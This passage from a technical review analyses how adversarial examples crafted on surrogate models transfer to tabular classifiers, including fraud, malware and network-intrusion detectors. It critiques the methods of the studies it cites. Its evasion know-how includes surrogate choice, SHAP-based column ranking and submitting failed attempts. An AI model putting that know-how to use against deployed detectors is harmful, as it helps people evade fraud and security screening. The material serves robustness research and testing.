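Mathov and colleagues call these transfer rates high, but most of the rows that fooled the surrogate didn't fool the target. On the loans, the surrogate had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for LightGBM and 0.72 for the random forest, so the reason isn't a weak surrogate. The stopping rule may be part of the reason, because the attack ends as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the row. The altered row is often just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may be slightly farther away.

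The rates may also include errors the target would have made anyway, since Mathov and colleagues don't mention removing rows the target already misclassified.

The version in brackets requires knowing which columns the target relies on. A black-box attacker can't look this up but can estimate it, as Itzhakev and colleagues did in a follow-up with a similar surrogate. They trained their own tree ensembles and ranked the columns by SHAP value. On a dataset of Twitter users labelled as hateful or not, the attack fooled the surrogate on 98.9% of rows whichever ranking it used. Only 8–14% of those rows fooled a gradient boosting or LightGBM target when the attack picked columns at random, compared with 85–87% when it used the ranking from a random forest.

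A network can respond to columns that the trees hardly use, which would explain why random picks worked on the surrogate and not on the targets. However, the best ranking didn't come from the same type of model as the target. When the target was LightGBM, the ranking from the attacker's own LightGBM model led to a transfer rate of only 46%.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues derive a measure of transfer from the same straight-line estimate of the loss that leads to FGSM. Write g for the target's gradient at a row and ĝ for the surrogate's. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best move against the surrogate has length ε and points along ĝ. The target's loss then rises by about

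ε · ‖g‖ · R, with R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when the attack on the surrogate lowers the target's loss. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would get a rise of ε‖g‖, so R is the fraction of that rise that transfers.

Suppose the target's gradient for income and loan amount is (0.4, −0.3), and ε is 0.5. A white-box attack raises the loss by 0.25. A surrogate with the gradient (0.3, −0.4) has an R of 0.96, and an attack that uses it raises the loss by 0.24. If the surrogate's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), R is 0 and the attack does not raise the loss.

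Two models can make the same prediction on every row and still have perpendicular gradients. In the loan table, applicants with higher incomes also asked for smaller loans. A model that predicts default for incomes below 40,000 and a model that predicts it for loans above 17,500 both classify all three applicants correctly. But the first has a gradient only along income, and the second only along the loan amount. Raising C's income to 45,000 therefore changes the first model's prediction but not the second's.

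For categories, the raw cosine between the two models' gradients can be misleading. Suppose the surrogate's gradient for car, debt consolidation and home repair is (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), and the target's is (−0.2, −0.6, −0.4). The swap scores are identical, because in both models car is 0.4 above debt consolidation and home repair is 0.2 above it. But the cosine is −0.71, which suggests that the attack would backfire. Subtracting the mean over the three categories from each gradient, as Majdandzic and colleagues did for DNA, gives (0.2, −0.2, 0) for both models and a cosine of 1. Testers should make this correction before measuring alignment on one-hot columns.

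An attacker can't compute R in the formula without the target's gradient, and a tree ensemble has no useful gradient to compare.

### Simpler surrogates

Demontis and colleagues also measure how much the surrogate's loss depends on the particular rows it was trained on. They train the surrogate on several samples from the same source and compute the variance of its loss at the attacked row:

V = E[L²] − (E[L])²,

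where E is the average over the training samples. If V is large, the attack may climb to a peak in the loss that exists only in one copy of the surrogate. Unlike R, an attacker can estimate V without any access to the target.

Complex models tend to have a larger V. Demontis and colleagues trained each type of model in a simple and a complex version, mostly by changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Within each type, the simple version was the better surrogate on average. It was also harder to fool as a target, because its gradients were smaller.

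The evidence on tables comes from DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps. Each app is a row of yes/no columns for permissions, suspicious web addresses and similar properties, and the researchers kept the 5,000 most informative columns. The attack could add at most 30 properties to a malicious app and could not remove any. The results largely matched those on digits. But DREBIN has no numerical columns and no categories with more than two options, so the theory remains untested on a table like Adult.

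Small changes easily fooled random forests on the digits, but the forests were much more robust on DREBIN. The attack on the digits changed nearly every pixel, so it was likely to cross some threshold on every path through the trees. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack on DREBIN changed only a few columns, and most trees probably didn't test them. An attack that swaps two or three categories resembles the one on DREBIN because it also changes few columns.

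*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) offers further evidence that a simple surrogate can be enough for tabular data. The targets are language models that classify network traffic. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, attacks computed on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time, and attacks computed on XGBoost 50.1%.

Later work on images supports both of Demontis and colleagues' explanations but finds that neither is complete. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that better-aligned gradients were associated with lower target accuracy under attack for every pair of models, but transfer often got worse late in the surrogate's training while alignment stayed high. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that smoothness, or how little the surrogate's gradient changes around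 an input, also correlates strongly with transfer. Smoothness matters more at larger budgets, where the altered input is farther from the point at which the gradients were aligned.

### When the surrogate agrees with the target

Nassiri and colleagues tested how well a surrogate attack works on two foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and on XGBoost. They used two datasets of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 with 75 numerical columns and N-BaIoT with 114. In each run, the targets learned from 2,000 labelled rows, and the attack started from test rows that the target had classified correctly. They averaged the results over five runs.

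Each surrogate had two hidden layers of 128 units and was trained on the target's output probabilities. The attack used 50 steps of PGD with momentum. The step size started at a quarter of the budget and halved every ten steps, so the steps could add up to almost five times the budget. This avoids the short steps that weakened PGD in other studies.

Surrogate fidelity, the share of unaltered rows on which surrogate and target give the same prediction, was about 98–99%. Nassiri and colleagues take this as a sign that the surrogates matched their targets well, but the tasks were easy. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 classified 99.8% of unaltered rows correctly. With two classes, models disagree only where one of them is wrong, so any network with 99% accuracy would agree with TabPFN-2.5 on at least 98.7% of rows, even if it was never trained on TabPFN's outputs.

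A random-noise control is more informative. For every budget ε, Nassiri and colleagues added a random number between −ε and ε to each column and counted how often that changed the target's prediction. They subtract this rate from the attack's success rate and call the difference the gap. At the largest budget on N-BaIoT, for example, the attack succeeded against XGBoost on 64.7% of rows and noise did so on 26.1%, for a gap of 0.386. The table gives their reported gaps, with budgets in standard deviations.

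| Target | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 at budget 0.20 (largest) | 0.543 at budget 0.30 (largest) |
| TabICL | 0.351 at 0.05, falling to 0.006 at 0.50 | 0.001 at 0.05, rising to 0.514 at 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.385 at 0.30 (largest) | 0.520 at 0.10 (largest), 0.386 at 0.50 |

TabICL's results on CIC-IDS2017 show why the control is necessary. At a budget of 0.50, the attack had a high success rate, but noise succeeded almost as often. The high rate therefore doesn't show whether the surrogate's gradient pointed in a useful direction, because once noise succeeds on most rows, the attack has little room to do better. At a budget of 0.05, the attack was clearly better than noise.

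Fidelity was nearly the same across these settings, while the gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.543, so high agreement on ordinary rows is a poor guide to whether the gradient transfers. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, found an even sharper contrast on handwritten digits. Their surrogate and 100 target networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. On average, an image that fooled the surrogate fooled only 8% of the networks but 74% of 100 random forests. Their attack places images very close to the surrogate's boundary, which makes transfer difficult, but 8% is still low for such similar models.

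The random-noise control used by Nassiri and colleagues is also somewhat too weak. The noise and the attack have the same limit per column, ε, but PGD tends to push columns all the way to the limit, while random numbers between −ε and ε are on average half that size. With 75 columns and ε = 0.20, a row at the limit in every column has moved an L2 distance of 1.73, and a typical noisy row about 1.00. Part of each gap may therefore come from the size of the change. Moving each column by exactly ε up or down at random would be a fairer comparison.

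Many transfer results have no such control. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM on a logistic regression that detects card fraud, then submitted the 36 rows that fooled it to a random forest, which misclassified 34 of them. The attack moved every column by 2.2. That changed the transaction amount only from 19.73 to 17.53, but it took one anonymised column from −0.15 to −2.35. Random changes of that size might fool the forest as well.

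The share of frauds detected stopped falling at 56%. This is odd because a larger FGSM step against a logistic regression always lowers the fraud score further, so a large enough step should hide every fraud. The frauds still detected may have had scores so close to 1 that the computed gradient was exactly zero and FGSM left those rows unchanged. The 36 rows that succeeded would then be the easiest cases.

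Nassiri and colleagues used only numerical columns, let the attack change all of them and enforced no relationships between them, so the gaps they reported don't show how well categorical swaps transfer. An equivalent control for categories would change the same number of categorical columns but choose the columns and their new values at random. Mathov and colleagues, whose attack changed mostly categories, did not include this control.

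## How well the attacks transfer: the measurements

Djilani and colleagues measured transfer between nine models: the five networks from TabularBench, XGBoost, a random forest, TabPFN and TabICL. They attacked each model with CAA at a budget of 0.5, then submitted the altered rows to the other eight. As before, they measured robust accuracy only on the positive class, such as phishing addresses.

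CAA combines the gradient attack CAPGD with the search attack MOEVA, so the results mix the transfer of both. When the source is XGBoost or the random forest, all the adversarial examples come from MOEVA. The table gives the targets' robust accuracy in percent.

| Source of the rows | XGBoost, LCLD | Random forest, LCLD | XGBoost, URL | XGBoost, WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 67.9 | 64.6 | 97.4 | 80.4 |
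| the target itself | 10.3 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| VIME | 10.2 | 6.5 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| RLN | 11.8 | 7.8 | 57.0 | 70.7 |
| TabNet | 24.2 | 28.1 | 77.9 | 67.4 |
| TabTransformer | 29.1 | 21.3 | 46.6 | 60.8 |
| TabPFN | 32.7 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| TabICL | 36.8 | 34.8 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| the other tree ensemble | 42.1 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| STG | 58.5 | 55.4 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

On LCLD, adversarial rows crafted against VIME lowered XGBoost's accuracy as much as a direct attack on XGBoost did. Nearly all of these rows came from gradient steps, since CAPGD alone lowered VIME's robust accuracy to 3.6% and adding the search lowered it only slightly further, to 2.8%. This is good evidence that gradient attacks on a small network can transfer to trees.

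The rows from VIME lowered the random forest's accuracy much further than the direct attack did. A perfect direct attack would have found those rows too, so the 27.5% accuracy under direct attack overstates the forest's robustness. The search may have been too short. Djilani and colleagues ran it for 100 generations and found that the number of generations mattered for both tree ensembles. A tester should therefore submit transferred rows even when a direct attack is possible, and report the lowest accuracy any attack reached.

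Transfer was weaker on the other two datasets. Under attacks from the best source model, XGBoost still scored 46.6% on URL and 56.7% on WIDS, far above the results of direct attacks. One likely reason for the difference is that LCLD is a hard task, on which every model misses at least 30% of the unpaid loans before any attack. Many LCLD rows probably lie close to every model's decision boundary, so a small shift can move them across several models' boundaries at once.

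The best surrogate for XGBoost also differed by dataset. It was VIME on LCLD (loans), TabTransformer on URL (web addresses) and TabICL on WIDS. An attacker who chose VIME because it worked well on LCLD would have done poorly on URL.

### Why transfer is stronger in one direction

On LCLD, adversarial rows crafted against VIME lowered the random forest's accuracy from 64.6% to 6.5%, but rows crafted against the forest lowered VIME's only from 67.1% to 53.4%. On WIDS, rows crafted against TabNet lowered the forest's accuracy from 49.3% to 11.9%, while rows crafted against the forest lowered TabNet's from 79.7% to 70.6%.

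Part of this asymmetry comes from how many rows the attack flipped on the source model. STG is the hardest model to attack, which partly explains why it looks like the worst surrogate in the table. On LCLD, CAA lowered STG's own accuracy by only 13.4 points, and the same rows lowered XGBoost's by 9.4 points, or 70% as much. For TabNet, the figures are 67.2 and 43.7 points, or 65%. So the few rows that succeeded against STG seem to have transferred about as well as TabNet's.

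This reading assumes that when an attack failed on the source, the target received the original row. Djilani and colleagues don't describe what they did with failed attacks, but their results fit the assumption, because the target did not lose more points than the source in any of the 216 combinations of source, target and dataset.

Thresholds in trees may also explain part of the asymmetry. Suppose a decision tree predicts repayment for incomes above 30,500. An attack on the tree only has to raise applicant C's income from 30,000 to 31,000. In the logistic regression from the earlier example, this lowers C's weighted sum from 0.3 to 0.24, and the model still predicts default. An attack on the logistic regression has to raise income by more than 5,000, which also crosses the tree's threshold. MOEVA looks for small changes, so the rows it produces may often lie just past a tree's threshold,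 and crossing it may have little effect on a network's output.

### Knowing only part of a foundation model's context

TabPFN and TabICL need no training on the task, so an attacker can build a copy of the target by giving the same public model some labelled rows. Djilani and colleagues tested how close those rows must be to the target's context, which held up to 10,000 rows. They gave the copy a tenth of the target's context, a fresh sample from the same training data, or the exact context, which makes the copy identical to the target.

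| Dataset | Target | No attack | A tenth of the context | Fresh sample | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFN | 59.6 | 46.0 | 32.6 | 9.2 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 59.6 | 43.4 | 27.9 | 10.1 |
| URL | TabPFN | 97.0 | 62.2 | | 25.4 |
| URL | TabICL | 96.7 | 53.5 | | 20.3 |
| WIDS | TabPFN | 70.5 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| WIDS | TabICL | 75.5 | 50.4 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

A tenth of TabPFN's context was almost as useful as all of it on WIDS, but the exact context mattered a great deal on LCLD. Djilani and colleagues write that a fresh sample is more effective than the exact context on LCLD, but in their results the exact context is more effective. URL has no result for a fresh sample because its whole training set fits in the context. Results for partial contexts varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 12.5 points.

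Another model can be a better surrogate than a copy of the target. On LCLD, adversarial rows made on VIME left TabPFN at 9.9%, while those made on a copy of TabPFN with a fresh sample left it at 32.6%. The two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, weren't especially good surrogates for each other. On URL, rows made on either one left the other at about 67–68%, whereas rows made on RLN brought TabICL down to 17.5%.

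### Simple surrogates against TabPFN

Adversarial rows crafted on RLN succeeded against TabICL, even though attacking TabICL directly with gradients hardly worked. CAPGD had full access to TabICL but left its accuracy on URL at 82.9%. Accuracy fell to 20.2% only after MOEVA attacked the rows on which CAPGD had failed. The rows crafted on RLN came almost entirely from gradient steps, so RLN's gradients were far more useful against TabICL than TabICL's own.

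A bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026), found the same pattern with even simpler surrogates. Scholten attacked three models: TabPFN version 2, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin). The main dataset was Wisconsin Breast Cancer, with 30 numerical columns and 142 test rows. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and ten random starts, and its budget limited how many standard deviations each column could change. The table shows how many test rows fooled TabPFN, calculated from the published transfer rates.

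| Budget | PGD on TabPFN itself | Rows from logistic regression | Rows from the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 24 | 91 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 117 | 120 |
| 1.00 | 56 | 129 | 129 |

TabPFN misclassified only three rows before the attack, so earlier mistakes can't explain the difference. The transferred rows show that TabPFN isn't much more robust than the linear models, although the direct attack alone makes it look that way.

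Increasing the number of random starts helped the direct attack more consistently than increasing the number of steps, which suggests that PGD often gets stuck near its starting point on TabPFN. Short steps can't explain the attack's failure, because Scholten set the step size so that the steps could add up to twice the budget. PGD doesn't get stuck this way on a logistic regression, because the gradient points in the same direction at every row. Any accurate model has to respond to roughly that direction.

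Transfer from TabPFN to the logistic regression was weaker. At a budget of 0.25, only seven of the 12 rows that fooled TabPFN also fooled the logistic regression. At the same budget, the attack on the logistic regression flipped 39 of its predictions, and 37 of those rows also fooled TabPFN, so the two models seem about equally fragile. Scholten suggests from this difference in transfer that TabPFN may be less robust than the linear models, which is a stronger conclusion than the counts support.

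Interpreting results at the larger budgets requires some caution, because moving all 30 measurements by a full standard deviation can turn a row into a typical member of the other class, in which case the new prediction may be reasonable. Scholten did not enforce relationships between columns or include a random-noise control.

Scholten repeated the test on four more datasets, using the weaker FGSM to save time.

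| Dataset | Test rows | Logistic regression to TabPFN, budget 0.25 | Same, budget 1.00 | TabPFN to logistic regression, budget 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,151 | 96.5% of 825 | 99.9% of 1,056 | 66.5% of 556 |
| Ionosphere | 88 | 45.5% of 66 | 84.8% of 79 | 74.2% of 66 |
| Connectionist Bench | 52 | 50.0% of 38 | 100% of 43 | 62.5% of 8 |
| Haberman's Survival | 77 | 100% of 1 | 100% of 7 | 16.7% of 36 |

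The percentages are shares of the rows that fooled the source model, so they aren't comparable with robust accuracy. Only Spambase clearly repeats the breast cancer result. On Ionosphere, transfer was about equally strong in both directions, and the last two datasets have too few successful attacks to support a conclusion. FGSM also exaggerates the asymmetry, because it finds the best possible attack on a logistic regression but, in Scholten's tests on synthetic data, missed many rows that PGD could flip on TabPFN.

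### Which attack transfers best

Djilani and colleagues tested one attack across several models. Zhou and colleagues, who developed LCSA, varied both the attack and the models. To test transfer to tree-based models, they attacked TabNet on the URL dataset and submitted the altered rows to XGBoost and LightGBM. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with TabNet's own result for comparison.

| Attack | TabNet (source) | XGBoost | LightGBM |
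|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| best-first search | 91.2 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| PGD | 47.5 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| CaFA | 28.1 | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| CAPGD | 20.5 | 51.2 | 64.5 |
| latent-space attack | 40.2 | 49.4 | 52.8 |
| MOEVA | 67.8 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| LCSA | 6.8 | 32.4 | 35.1 |

XGBoost's accuracy on LCSA's rows was less than half its accuracy on PGD's rows. LCSA was also the most successful attack on TabNet itself, so some of its advantage on XGBoost may come from having more successful rows to transfer.

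MOEVA lowered TabNet's accuracy by only 25.6 points but XGBoost's by 60.3, which is odd. If the attack was transferred from TabNet, many rows that failed to fool TabNet must have fooled XGBoost. But Zhou and colleagues contrast LCSA with MOEVA's slow "black-box evolutionary searches", so the search may have run on XGBoost directly. In that case, the 60.3-point drop doesn't measure transfer.

The tests between networks suggest that Zhou and colleagues did submit failed attempts. On LCLD, CAPGD lowered STG's accuracy by only 10 points, but the same rows lowered TabNet's by 38 points, to 29.3%. Djilani and colleagues used CAA, which should be at least as strong as CAPGD, yet their rows crafted against STG left TabNet at 58.9% on the same dataset. If failed attempts explain the difference, an attacker should submit them, because a row that fails against a robust surrogate may still fool a weaker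 target.

Zhou and colleagues compared LCSA with CaFA, CAPGD and MOEVA on six pairs of networks and five datasets. LCSA produced the lowest or joint lowest robust accuracy in all 30 cases.

| Source and target | Dataset | CaFA | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer to TabNet | URL | 58.2 | 52.4 | 76.5 | 45.8 |
| TabNet to TabTransformer | URL | 45.3 | 38.6 | 65.2 | 25.4 |
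| TabTransformer to TabNet | LCLD | 38.5 | 32.1 | 48.5 | 22.8 |
| TabNet to TabTransformer | LCLD | 55.4 | 51.9 | 63.8 | 42.4 |
| TabNet to STG | LCLD | 64.1 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 58.6 |
| TabNet to STG | CTU | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

MOEVA transferred better than the gradient attacks on trees, but worse between networks. Attacks transferred better from TabNet to TabTransformer on one dataset and better in the opposite direction on the other, so the asymmetry depends on the dataset as well as the pair of models.

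On CTU, a direct LCSA attack brought TabNet down to 10.6%, but the rows it produced had no effect on STG or TabTransformer. All direct attacks on those two models had also failed. Even a very successful attack on the surrogate may not transfer, because the target may not depend on the columns that the attacker can change.

### Do coordinated changes cross tree splits?

Zhou and colleagues argue that LCSA succeeds on trees because it shifts related columns together. A tree ensemble often bases a prediction on several columns at once, and in their view ordinary attacks fail to cross all the necessary thresholds because they shift each column in isolation.

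Suppose a tree predicts repayment when income is above 35,000 and the loan is below 19,000. C has an income of 30,000 and a loan of 20,000. Raising only the income to 38,000 doesn't change the prediction. With the link from the loan table, LCSA would also lower the loan to 18,000, which satisfies both conditions.

The same link can also make an attack fail. If the tree instead required an income above 35,000 and a loan above 19,000, raising the income alone would be enough, but LCSA would automatically lower the loan too, and the attack would fail. Coordination helps only when the tree's rules follow the relationships in the data. Trees trained on those data may often have such rules, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

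Zhou and colleagues' description of ordinary attacks is also not quite right. PGD usually moves many columns in the same step, but it takes each direction from the network's gradient and does not account for how the columns vary together. Every leaf of a tree gives a prediction, so a tree cannot "natively reject" samples in sparse leaves, contrary to their claim.

The latent-space attack provides some support for the general idea that changing related columns together helps. It was much weaker than CAPGD against TabNet (40.2% versus 20.5%), but slightly stronger against XGBoost and clearly stronger against LightGBM. Like LCSA, it tends to move related columns together, because it makes changes through a compressed representation of the whole row. But it doesn't learn which columns depend on which, so if coordination is what helps, LCSA's directed links may not be necessary.

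A proper test would remove the links from LCSA and submit the new rows to the same trees. Zhou and colleagues removed the links in tests on networks, where the attack became much weaker, but they didn't repeat this on trees. The evidence for trees comes from one source model and one dataset, and nobody counted how many splits each attack crossed.

### Invalid rows that count as correct

Like TabularBench, Zhou and colleagues count invalid altered rows as correctly classified. If 30 of 100 altered rows break a rule, robust accuracy can't fall below 30%, even if the target misclassifies the other 70.

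This could greatly change how the attacks compare. On URL, 25.7% of CAPGD's rows broke one of the dataset's rules before any final repair, compared with 29.5% of MOEVA's and 4.1% of LCSA's. If all of these rows were counted as correctly classified, XGBoost's accuracy on the valid rows alone would be about 34% under CAPGD, 11% under MOEVA and 30% under LCSA. LCSA's lead over CAPGD would shrink from 19 points to about 5, and MOEVA would be the strongest of the three attacks. These figures are rough because the rule-breaking rates are averages over five source models.

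But the transfer results, like those for direct attacks, don't seem to follow the stated rule that rows breaking a constraint count as correct. On LCLD, 48.9% of CAPGD's rows broke a constraint, so under that rule TabNet's accuracy could not have fallen below 48.9%, yet the transfer from STG left it at 29.3%.

Counting only rows that exceed LCSA's learned limit as invalid doesn't resolve this. In one test Zhou and colleagues ran on URL, only 64.4% of the rows from PGD with averaged embeddings met the limit. If the rest had counted as correctly classified, average robust accuracy would have been at least 33%, but they report 23.3%. LCSA's rows probably transfer better than CAPGD's, but how much better is uncertain.

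Scholten applied no validity rules, so the transfer rates count every altered row, including impossible ones. The breast cancer data includes the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, and the attack could raise one while lowering another. Some of the rows behind the very high transfer rates may therefore describe cells that could not exist.

### Transfer compared with repeated queries

Query attacks need no surrogate, so comparing them with surrogate attacks can show how much an attacker loses by relying on transfer. Itzhakev and colleagues made this comparison on intensive-care data from the same competition as WIDS, with 74 columns instead of 186. The table gives success rates for the surrogate attack and for two query attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump. The boundary attack's average number of queries per row is in brackets.

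| Target | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Surrogate, random columns | Surrogate, best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% (902) | 98.0% | 8.2% | 40.5% |
| LightGBM | 98.7% (2,910) | 97.9% | 11.2% | 32.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.9% (911) | 98.2% | 21.4% | 48.9% |
| Random forest | 99.2% (3,532) | 99.2% | 10.0% | 40.1% |

HopSkipJump used about 120,000 queries per row. The surrogate attack fooled its surrogate on 87–89% of rows, so most of its failures were failures to transfer to the target. Djilani and colleagues also found weak transfer to XGBoost on WIDS.

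The success rates make the advantage of querying look larger than it is, though. Both query attacks start with a large change that fools the target, then try to bring the row closer to the original, so success is almost guaranteed when there is no limit on distance. On the dataset of Twitter users, the query attacks changed about 103 of the 109 changeable columns, while the surrogate attacks changed about seven. An autoencoder trained to spot unusual rows flagged all of the boundary attack's rows on that dataset, but it also flagged nearly all of the rows from most surrogate attacks.

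The results by Djilani and colleagues are more useful for comparing attacks under equal budgets. They attacked XGBoost directly with MOEVA, which queries the target. At a budget of 0.5, the best transfer attack matched MOEVA on LCLD but fell well short of it on URL and WIDS.

Itzhakev and colleagues also tested a private dataset of video broadcasts. The surrogate attack succeeded on about 50% of rows against every target, whichever ranking it used, compared with 50–68% for HopSkipJump. Half of the attacked rows came from each class, and against the random forest the surrogate attack succeeded on exactly 50.0% of rows with all five methods of choosing columns. It may therefore have flipped every row of one class and none of the other. If so, the 50.0% reflects a bias in the target more than the quality of the surrogate.

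Surrogate attacks are clearly faster than query attacks. Itzhakev and colleagues report that query attacks took an average of 518 seconds per row and surrogate attacks took 244. Almost all of the 244 seconds went into training the surrogate and the models that rank the columns, which an attacker has to do only once. After that, altering a row took 0.08 seconds.

### How much of this is transfer of categories?

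These studies give little information about categorical features.

| Study | Columns | Categorical columns |
|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues | 28, 63 and 186 | number not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | 28 to 24,222 | number not reported |
| Itzhakev and colleagues | 115, 74 and 23 | some, number not reported |
| Scholten | 30 in the main dataset | none |

None of the four studies measures the transfer of category swaps separately, and none reports how many of the successful rows contained one. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, the budget of 0.5 may have ruled out swaps, as it may have in the original tests of CAA. If so, the striking transfer from VIME to XGBoost on LCLD came entirely from changes to numerical columns. Djilani and colleagues also tried a budget of 1 in direct attacks on the foundation models, but that is still too small for a swap.

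LCSA can swap categories more freely, so some of its transferred rows may contain new categories. However, Zhou and colleagues tested trees only on URL, where most columns are counts and lengths. A similar test on LCLD would reveal more about categories.

Itzhakev and colleagues encoded categories as integers. In the intensive-care data, they used regression models to keep dependent columns consistent with the rest of the row. Two of those columns hold codes for the affected body system and the diagnosis. A regression treats these codes as quantities, so a patient whose other values lie between those of two groups can be assigned the code of an unrelated third group.

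The closest evidence on how categorical columns affect transfer is the surrogate attack by Mathov and colleagues on Airbnb listings, which changed mostly categorical columns and transferred poorly to tree models. But the dataset, surrogate and stopping rule all differed from those in the other studies, so the categorical columns may not explain the poor transfer. To isolate their effect, a tester could attack the same rows twice with the same surrogate, changing only the numerical columns in one run and only the categorical columns in the other.
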